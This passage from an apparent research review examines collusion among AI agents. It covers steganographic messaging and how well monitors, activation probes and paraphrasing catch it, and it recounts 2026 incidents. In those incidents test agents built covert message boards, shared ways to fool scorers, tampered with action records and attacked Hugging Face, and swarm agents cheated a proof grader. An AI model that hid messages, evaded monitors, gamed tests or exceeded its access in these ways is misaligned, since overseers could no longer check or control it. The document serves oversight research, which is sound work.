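This result is limited because the scale measures only how much each firm specialises and how unequally the firms share each product. If both firms cut their output of both products in the same proportion, prices would rise but neither measure would change. Firms that learned to collude in that way would escape the rules, and their collusion would not appear in the results. Comparing prices with and without the rules would show whether buyers were better off.

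Garra's experiment did measure prices, and it also found that penalties worked better than warnings. It compared three remedies, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. One warned sellers in the prompt that regulators were monitoring the market. Another deducted expected damages from a seller's profits, and the deduction grew as long as prices stayed above the competitive level. The last added a third seller that set random prices centred on the old competitive price.

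| Remedy | Price index, "protect profitability" prompt | Price index, "undercutting sells more" prompt | Runs above the competitive price, "protect profitability" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level even though nobody had told the agents about them. The agents saw only that high prices had become less profitable. The third seller had the largest effect, which fits Idowu and colleagues' example of the French mobile market, where three incumbents stopped holding back cheap tariffs when a fourth operator entered in 2012. However, a new competitor takes customers as well as disrupting collusion, and prices below the competitive level aren't necessarily good. Garra used one model and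 few runs, so the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the exact figures.

Penalties of this kind need a standard for what honest agents would have done. In a simulated market, the experimenters can calculate the competitive price or output because they know every firm's costs and how customers respond to prices. A regulator of a real market would have to estimate both. No comparable formula exists for agents that review one another's code, although an overseer could plant known errors and penalise pairs that let each other's mistakes through.

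## Experiments on hidden messages and on ways to suppress them

An overseer who reads agents' messages may still miss collusion, because agents can hide a few bits inside reports that look like ordinary work. Current models can do this fairly reliably once told how, although the text often looks strange. Penalties based on outcomes don't require an overseer to read the messages.

### Why agents would hide messages

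This line of research began with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), which studied agents that break a system's rules together and use steganography to conceal it. The paper explains the incentive by splitting an agent's objective into its main goal, such as making money, and the conditions attached to it, such as not committing fraud. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest work scores 10, collusion adds 5 and getting caught subtracts 10. Collusion then scores 5 if it is caught and 15 if it stays hidden. Training that rewards the total score would favour hidden collusion, even if nobody intended this and the agent has no wish to deceive. Penalising only the collusion that an overseer can read therefore gives agents a reason to hide it.

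There is some evidence that training can produce hidden messages in this way. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues used reinforcement learning to study collusion between language models. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), simple forms of steganography emerged from badly specified rewards as well as from explicit instructions, and paraphrasing the agents' messages did not always stop it.

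Two agents also need to agree on how to hide and read a message. Motwani and colleagues note that the most secure methods also require a shared key or shared random data. Agents might settle on a simple method without discussing it, as a Schelling point. In the main experiments below, however, researchers either supplied the method or gave the agents a chance to agree on one in private. The success rates therefore apply to agents that already share a method.

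### How much models can hide

Motwani and colleagues (2024) judged that models had limited steganographic abilities, though these were improving quickly and GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three of the smaller commercial models. Each model had to answer an ordinary question and hide a phrase of up to 20 characters in its answer, using one of six encoding rules. Another copy of the model, which knew the rule but not the phrase, then tried to recover it. Each model made 2,400 attempts.

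| Model | Phrases recovered | Range across the six rules | Texts with the coded phrase in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53% | 9% to 83% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 5% to 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89% | 83% to 99% | 13% |

The phrases came from a list of 412, and choosing one takes 8.7 bits. That is already more than the 6.6 bits two sellers need to agree on one of 100 prices, and the receivers did not have the list.

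Many of these successes would not have fooled a careful overseer. The last column counts texts that contained the coded phrase as an intact string of code or as nonsense words, both of which a filter could search for. Such texts account for about three-quarters of GPT-5.4-mini's successes, but no more than 15% of Gemini's. The 2024 description of these abilities as limited no longer fits Gemini 3.5 Flash, at least when it has a rule to follow, and stronger models may do better.

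Gemini often hid the phrase in its text in a way the rule had not specified. Tailor and colleagues could reconstruct the phrase from 43% of Gemini's texts when they checked for the patterns they expected, and from 71% after they added six more patterns. They still could not explain 498 of the 2,140 phrases that Gemini had recovered. An overseer who searches only for known methods of hiding would therefore miss many hidden messages.

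Looking for odd writing worked better. Tailor and colleagues had a language model rate how suspicious each text seemed, without telling it the phrase or the rule. For five of the six additional patterns, it rated Gemini's altered text as more suspicious than an ordinary answer in 93% to 100% of comparisons. For the remaining pattern the figure was 72%, so some of these texts would often go undetected.

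The amount of text involved helps explain the oddness. In one example, Gemini hid a 12-character phrase in 96 words. At about four tokens for every three words, that text could have carried roughly 0.75 arbitrary bits per token. This is close to the entropy ceiling assumed earlier for free-form text from a trained assistant, which leaves the writer almost no freedom to make the text sound natural.

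A length cap would restrict this method. A 32-token message holds about 24 words, which would hide three characters at the same rate. But two digits are enough to name one of 100 prices.

Length was already a constraint in the experiment. One of the rules needs at least 2L − 1 sentences to hide L letters, so a 12-letter phrase takes at least 23. GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of its 400 attempts under this rule, and its partner recovered only 35 phrases. Gemini wrote too few in 28 attempts, and its partner recovered 380.

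The receiver's ability matters as much as the sender's. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini. Gemini recovered 157 of the hidden phrases, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. A team of different models might therefore find it harder to communicate secretly, but this protection largely disappears if the receiver learns what to look for. On another set of 72 texts, Claude recovered five phrases with the original instructions and 57 when the instructions explained where the signal was.

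Receivers also repaired damaged messages. Tailor and colleagues edited Gemini's texts so that the hidden phrase differed by one character, and Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. In many of these cases, it probably guessed the intended spelling. Slightly garbling messages may therefore fail to disrupt a hidden phrase, although a receiver could not guess the original value of an altered number, such as a price.

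Small open models vary widely in how well they recover hidden messages. Qwen3-4B recovered four-bit messages in 91% of attempts. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters recovered fewer than 10% of their messages across eight rules, and when they succeeded, it was mostly because the sender had written the message openly.

Developers or attackers can also build the ability to hide messages into a model. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes five open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, modified to hide 32 bits in their answers. Their average scores on ordinary tests fell by 0.8% to 6.4%, so a drop in performance would be a poor warning sign. The models' internal activity still distinguished all five from the unmodified versions.

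Agents that can write and run code may no longer have to hide messages through their own choice of words. Rose and colleagues cite *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), in which Rippin and colleagues show that models with coding tools and suitable shared resources can implement secure steganography. This makes the clumsy texts above much less reassuring to an overseer. However, real software can have flaws even when its method is secure in theory, and Tailor and colleagues mention work by Cao and others that found statistical traces left by such programs.

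### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

An overseer needs examples of ordinary messages to judge whether a new message looks ordinary, but may be unable to tell which past messages had no hidden content. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what a message lets its reader do. It compares the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code.

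Let U be the best average score an agent can achieve on a task that the overseer chooses. The value of a message to the receiver is

I(receiver) = U(receiver, with message) − U(receiver, without message),

and I(sentinel) has the same form. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Suppose a receiver and a sentinel each have to guess which of 100 prices a seller will choose. Without a message, both are right 1% of the time. Reading the seller's sales report raises the receiver's accuracy to 91% and the sentinel's to 10%, gains of 90 and 9 percentage points. The gap between these gains is 81 points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain of 90 gives a normalised gap of 0.9, meaning 90% of the report's usefulness was available only to the receiver.

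The gap is measured in task success rather than bits, which makes it suitable for short harmful messages. Here, a payload of under 7 bits produces almost the largest possible gap. Making the report ten times as long would not change the result if the extra text contained no information about prices. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor.

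The method depends heavily on choosing the right task and sentinel. If the overseer tests whether the sales report helps with forecasting demand, the hidden price does not help and the gap may be zero. A sentinel that is worse at the task than the receiver can produce a positive gap even when the message hides nothing. A colluding receiver that recognises the test could also ignore the hidden information and make the gap disappear. The overseer would do better to watch decisions the receiver has a reason to get right, such as the prices it charges.

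### Detecting hidden signals in conversation

Rose and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect collusion in a simulated blackjack game. One player counted cards to track when the odds favoured the players, and signalled the state of the deck to a partner through casual conversation. The partner then adjusted its bets. The pair invented a new code in private before each of 20 games. Each signal had three possible values and carried at most 1.58 bits, so an eight-hand game required no more than 12.7 bits.

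The pairs had mixed success. The correlation between the partner's bets and the state of the deck averaged 0.42, compared with about zero for honest players. It exceeded 0.5 in 11 of the 20 games, but in one game it was −0.88, so the partner mostly bet the wrong way.

Language-model judges read the conversations from these 20 games and from 20 honest ones. The judges' results depended greatly on the model and on the information it had.

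| Judge | What it received | Colluding games caught, out of 20 | Honest games wrongly flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | A description of the threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | The description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | A description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
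| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples of collusion on committees | 11 | 0 |

The perfect score shows that a capable reader with relevant examples could detect the signals in the text, so they were far from perfectly concealed. But an overseer often won't know what form collusion will take, and the examples of committees better represent that situation. Given those examples, Claude missed nine of the 20 colluding games.

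### Reading agents' internal states

Rose and colleagues also built NARCBench, a set of tests for monitors that read the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The training data comes from 50 committee scenarios, each run once with honest agents and once with two of the four agents instructed to steer the vote. Not every pair complied, so the researchers kept 36 of the collusive runs. They recorded activations as the agents produced public messages, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the colluders from the honest agents.

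The probe gives each agent a score, and the monitor has to combine these scores because it has no information about which agents might be colluding. One method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the difference is 1.95 − 0.15, or 1.8. A large difference suggests two agents are doing something the others are not. Other methods use only the highest score, or compare the activations directly.

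Rose and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for committees on subjects left out of training, for unfamiliar kinds of work such as code review and news reporting, and for the blackjack games. The last two columns give the range across five ways of combining the evidence.

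| Model | Committees, best method | Unfamiliar work | Blackjack signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method differed between models and tasks. An overseer has to choose one before knowing which will work, so the top of each range is optimistic.

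AUROC also makes the monitor look more useful than it would be in practice. When Rose and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught 38% of collusive runs on unfamiliar work. If ten runs in every 1,000 are collusive, this monitor would catch about four of them and raise about ten false alarms, so most of its alarms would be wrong. On the blackjack games, the best method caught every collusive run at the same false-alarm rate.

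The excellent blackjack results probably reflect the instructions to collude as well as the hidden signals. The colluders had different instructions from the honest players, so the probe may partly detect that an agent has been told to deceive. Rose and colleagues' precautions against this included varying the wording of the committee scenarios and giving all agents identical final questions. They also tested their probes on agents that had no instructions to collude but sometimes approved each other's work without being able to check it. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three did no better than chance. The probes may therefore be least useful for collusion that arises without instructions.

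Larger teams are also harder to monitor. The best detection score on unfamiliar work was 0.64 for teams of eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, and 0.88 for teams of four. Telling agents they were being evaluated lowered most scores slightly. Rose and colleagues mention later work by Das and others in which the ranking of runs stayed largely the same when agents knew they were monitored, but the share of collusion caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

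### Monitoring agents from outside

A company can read the activations of models it runs, but when agents from different companies meet in a market, nobody can read the activations of them all. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a monitor for this setting that uses only messages, the tools agents call and the timing of their actions. In the planned tests, colluders keep changing their secret code to evade the monitor. Ghanem labels all the accuracy figures as placeholders for future measurements, so nobody yet knows how well the monitor works.

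Ghanem proves a limit on every monitor of this kind. It is a looser form of the earlier limit on detectors, extended to monitors with access to only some of the messages. For the agent that shifts its two phrasings from 50–50 to 55–45, a monitor that pools 100 independent messages and has a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 51% of such collusion. With access to only a quarter of those messages, it can catch at most about 26%. An overseer might therefore gain more from keeping complete records across sessions than from a more sophisticated test of each message. Ghanem identifies payloads spread over several sessions as a serious weakness of current monitors.

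Tools give agents more places to hide information, such as the order of their calls or the values they supply. Agents can then spread the same hidden message across more places and change each one less. Ghanem expects strict input formats to reduce how much agents can hide, for example by removing unnecessary spaces and converting equivalent inputs to one standard form.

### Removing the room to hide

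Overseers can also alter or restrict messages without trying to detect hidden information. In paraphrasing, another model rewrites each message in its own words. This removes information hidden in the exact wording, but not information hidden in the choice of what to say. Motwani and colleagues consider paraphrasing insufficient for this reason, and add that it often makes agents worse at their tasks.

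The table compares the options for the Fermat proof team's 32-token status notes, again at 1 bit per token. The content of a note accounts for at most 7.9 bits. The ceilings in the table are calculated, not measured.

| Treatment of the note | Most it can hide | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 bits | None |
| Perfect paraphrasing | 7.9 bits | Another model must rewrite every note and may introduce errors |
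| Fixed form with statement and status | 7.9 bits | Agents can't report anything the form leaves out |
| Four status symbols only | 2 bits | The note no longer identifies the statement |

Perfect paraphrasing and a fixed form put the same ceiling on hidden messages because both let the agent choose only the content. For a simple status note, the form is clearly better because it needs no extra model. Paraphrasing makes more sense for reports whose content nobody can list in advance, but the wider range of content also gives the agent more room to hide a message.

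In the blackjack games, pairs used different kinds of remarks to signal different states of the deck, so a faithful paraphrase would probably preserve many of the signals. Restricting messages to a fixed form would work better, because players don't need to chat to bet. But the card counter could still signal through the size of a bet. The 11 whole-dollar amounts from $15 to $25 can carry up to 3.5 bits, more than twice what each signal required. To prevent this, the overseer would also have to fix the size of that player's bets, which would interfere with the game.

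Symbols that honest agents rarely use still add to a form's capacity. A form with 16 codes can carry 4 bits per message, even if honest agents use one code 90% of the time. Merging the 15 rare codes into three would reduce the capacity to 2 bits. But rare codes may report the most important events, such as a serious error or a dead end, and merging them would make those warnings less precise. Agents can also give permitted symbols meanings of their own, as Buscemi and colleagues found with numerical messages.

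An experiment on any of these measures has to distinguish removing a hidden message from making it harder to read. Tailor and colleagues found 168 texts from which they could reconstruct the hidden phrase even though the receiving model had failed. If paraphrasing had caused such failures, a count of recovered phrases would have wrongly treated those messages as removed. A stronger receiver, or one with better instructions, might recover them later. Researchers should therefore test the altered messages with the best reader available and report both how many bits survive and how well the team does its ordinary work.

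### Whether brevity makes messages harder to read

Shorter messages leave less room for hidden information, but they may also be harder for an overseer to understand. Repetition in ordinary writing helps readers resolve ambiguities and notice mistakes. Agents under pressure to save tokens might drop it and develop their own abbreviations.

The evidence that limits on length make models' text less readable is indirect. Anwar and colleagues quote reasoning from OpenAI's o3 that is worded so unusually that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt to encode something. They cite similar signs in other reasoning models, but do not attribute them to limits on length. They also cite experiments by Skaf and others in which models hid prohibited reasoning to avoid a penalty. Restricting what models may say can therefore make their text less readable, but a limit on length may not have the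 same effect.

An overseer could use the steganographic gap to test this. It could give the team budgets of, say, 256, 128, 64 and 32 tokens, and compare how much the messages help the intended receiver and a sentinel at each budget. If the messages keep helping the receiver but stop helping the sentinel as the budget shrinks, the agents have started to write in a way that outsiders can't follow. The gap would not show whether they were colluding or had merely invented a useful shorthand, but this hardly matters for setting a cap, since the overseer can no longer check the messages in either case. One remedy would be to give the agents abbreviations with fixed meanings in advance.

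A cap can also prevent agents from checking one another's work. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on agents that approved work they couldn't check, in an environment designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. A character-counting bug in that environment prevents the two agents from sending each other enough information to verify the work. At least one agent behaved collusively in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those 229 contained any written sign of it. The limit made honest approval impossible, but it may not have caused the approvals, since some agents may simply have shown poor judgement and there was no comparison without the bug. An overseer who caps messages between agents that review each other's work should therefore leave room for the evidence they need, or let the reviewer inspect the work directly.

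## Agents that made their own channels: incidents of 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided which channels the agents had. In several incidents in 2026, agents that developers meant to keep apart found their own channels and used them to cheat on tests. In the best documented incident, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

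### How the July message board began

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in separate sandboxes. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

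The sandboxes shared an internal service from which agents could download software. An agent stuck on an impossible task noticed other agents using the service, realised it could leave short notes there, and first posted one asking for ideas. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. Over five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI.

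### From requests to assignments

On the first evening, many of the messages were requests for help, but later most shared findings. Of the roughly 75,000 messages and files that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about half shared information or ideas, a quarter asked for something, and only about 5% were explicitly about coordination.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder gave it a file of notes. The newcomer thought the agents were duplicating too much work, so it began assigning jobs. It sent hundreds, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work originating from this coordinator.

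The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They named an owner for each shared item, asked others to hold off while they worked on it, and announced risky steps in advance so that others could veto them. When one shared item disappeared and its owner didn't respond, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the item from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before a riskier step. It received none, which was likely given how little time the others had to respond.

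After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents started signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. However, one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Schroeder de Witt had expected capable agents to authenticate one another this way.

Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble working with long-lived peers when there is no clear hierarchy. The July agents started without a hierarchy and built one through messages, which suggests that a group with a channel and enough time can overcome part of this difficulty.

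### What the agents achieved together

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example concerns the scorer, the program that marks the test. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats that answer. With a shared board, agents about to submit could arrange for information about the scorer to reach those still working.

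Other experiments risked making an agent fail its own task. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for them. A lone agent would have had little reason to run such an experiment, because it would have failed its task and had nobody to pass the result to. The agents also built modified versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, and tools for tampering with the records of their own actions.

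The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from one of the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join the attack. It involved more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Their main goal was to learn how the scorer worked.

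During the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer. They may not have needed one, because within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they believed the scorer would read their records and reject improperly obtained answers, so they didn't submit them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Communication had given the agents the answers, but it had also spread this false belief, which kept hundreds of them busy for days.

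### When the permitted bandwidth is zero

OpenAI had not authorised these agents to communicate with each other, so their official bandwidth limit was zero. But they needed software, and the service that supplied it also let them leave information where others could find it. Like the bill in Lampson's example, the service was necessary for the work but could also carry other information.

OpenAI had closed an earlier version of this channel without meaning to. Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the same service since May. Heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI responded to the outage and to a security breach by replacing the service, withdrawing a shared credential and restricting the requests that agents could make. The leaders handling incidents did not yet realise that the agents had a message board. Replacing the service erased the board, but agents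 were communicating again by a different method within a day of the tests restarting. The model behind most of the July activity had trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned to look for one.

Each entry in the new channel was short, so agents had to split files into pieces to share them, about 190 per file on average. The incident shows that a limit on the length of each message would have achieved little. The most harmful messages were also among the easiest to fit in. For example, a random access key of 30 letters and digits takes about 179 bits, a third of the most that a 32-token message can carry. The incident doesn't show that a low total capacity would have been enough for everything the agents did, because the traffic came to more than a million entries.

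The German wiki mentioned at the start was also an officially closed channel. Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* that its users were OpenAI agents with permission to read the internet but not to write on it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-chosen names over six weeks, or about five messages per name. A limit of five messages per agent would have left much of this traffic untouched, even though the agents were sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites.

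Agents from other companies have done similar things. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that agents the company had asked to look for gaps communicated between isolated machines through covert channels. Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) describes these channels as slow.

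Removing an unnecessary shared service is still worthwhile, because it may close the easiest route. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that OpenAI's agents didn't need the kind of service they used, and that they should have had to request software from an outside operator, who would put it where they could only read it. That would have made the channel much harder to write to, though the requests could still carry some information.

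### Too much traffic to read

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the result a "slop-vestigation".

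The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, when an attacking agent submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly.

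Another reason for caution is that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that their readers had lied to protect these agents, but doubt they would have noticed such lies. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family.

All this favours limits on message volume, even where a limit can't prevent a short harmful message. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages take about 194 hours to read, so five people could finish them in a working week. It would take longer in practice because many of the messages made little sense without their context, and some were files. An overseer could instead base the limit on the available reading time. One person reading for eight hours a day could check 2,880 messages at that speed, which would allow each of 1,200 agents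 a little over two a day, whereas the July agents sent about 12 each.

A message cap would still leave most of the reading to do, though. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. Reducing the amount of reading means running fewer agents or stopping them sooner. Stopping them sooner could also reduce unauthorised communication directly, since OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the board.

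Shorter messages are not necessarily easier to read. The agents wrote in dense strings of abbreviations and task names. Wijk and colleagues often saw other agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, possibly because the agents were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Anderson worries that training agents to work together under token budgets will make their messages even harder for people to interpret. A limit on the number of messages therefore seems safer than a tight limit on their length.

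Heavy traffic can also make agents easier to detect. The outage on 4 July led OpenAI to investigate the service and discover that agents had taken control of it. Agents sending a tenth as much traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. An overseer who sets a volume limit should therefore treat attempts to exceed it as a warning sign, and keep measuring traffic on services that agents aren't supposed to use for messages.

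### Giving agents a channel that people can watch

OpenAI concluded that communication between agents is not inherently a problem. It trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and banning communication would prevent this. It is concerned about agents on supposedly independent tasks that communicate through other channels.

In a Google DeepMind paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and five colleagues propose giving agents an open channel that people can inspect, in the hope that the agents will have less reason to improvise a hidden one. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from exercises to unsolved problems. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that automatically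 stored every proof the grading program accepted. The researchers told them to collaborate and forbade cheating.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them found a way to get a false proof past the grader. The library stored that agent's false proofs alongside the real ones, and agents browsing for useful techniques found them and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems. Each problem closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof, so honest agents were running out of problems to work on, and some that had at first refused to cheat began to do it too.

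The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that, in the final count, nine agents cheated readily, five cheated after hesitating, 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed. The objectors examined the false proofs, warned others privately and on the public board, and sent complaints to what they believed was a line to the organisers. Nobody read the complaints until the run ended, and the agents could not remove a false proof themselves. The same division between cheats and objectors appeared in other runs.

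The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have removed the audit. That is true of the first agent to cheat, which found the flaw alone. Without the library, however, each of the other 13 would have had to discover the trick or hear about it from another agent. The audit also achieved very little in the time available, since most agents remained unaware of the problem. It would have been better to keep the bulletin board open and hold each new proof back from the library until it had passed a stronger check. Capping message length would have made little difference, because the trick spread mainly through stored proofs.

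The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether honest sharing helped. The agents could study one another's accepted proofs while they solved the first 37 problems, but Paglieri and colleagues had no comparable group working without a library. The agents may have solved those problems because they were easier, not because they could share proofs.

According to tbreak, Paglieri and colleagues contrast the objections in their experiment with the lack of dissent among agents using hidden channels. This contrast gives some support for open channels, but the groups also differed in which agents took part. Anderson points out that the July agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The mathematics agents all had the channels from the start, so they included many with no interest in cheating.

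An official channel may not be enough for several other reasons. OpenAI believes its agents improvised channels partly because training with the collaboration tool had taught them that working with other agents is useful. In rare cases during training, they found unofficial ways to collaborate when the tool was switched off, and the training then reinforced this. An official channel might therefore encourage agents to look for a replacement whenever it is unavailable. OpenAI could try to prevent this by penalising improvised channels in training, but Anderson, like Motwani and colleagues, warns that such penalties can teach agents to conceal what they do.

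An official channel is also unsuitable for agents that are supposed to work independently. If OpenAI had let agents discuss ExploitGym openly, they could have exchanged answers, and their scores would no longer have measured what each could do alone. Removing shared services is the better approach for such tests.

When agents need to cooperate, monitoring their channel is useful only if someone acts on what it reveals. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The July agents wrote most of their messages in readable text and, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, tampered with records to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. Someone who had read the board and had the authority to stop the run could probably have prevented much of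 the attack.

### What is missing from the incidents

None of the incidents had a comparison group. To measure the July board's effect, OpenAI would need to know what the same agents would have done without it. Some had begun looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, and one might have attacked Hugging Face on its own. Wijk and colleagues did not test this experimentally and say it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents rather than distracting them. Anderson cites an Anthropic test in which a coordinated group found about as many software vulnerabilities per token as agents working separately, though he expects coordination to matter more in real attacks.

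Nobody measured the channels' capacity. The message counts show how much the agents sent, which could be far more or far less than they needed. A cap that removed 99% of the traffic might have stopped the agents if they depended on exchanging thousands of files, but it might have changed little if a few hundred messages caused most of the damage.

The number of agents that joined the attack is also a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public chatbot.

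In a controlled version, researchers would give the same model the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment. Some groups of agents would have no shared service, some would have a board limited to a few messages per agent, and others would have an unrestricted board. Researchers could then count how many groups reached each milestone and how many agents left their assigned task. They would need many separate groups for each condition, because 1,200 agents that read the same board provide only one observation of group behavior.
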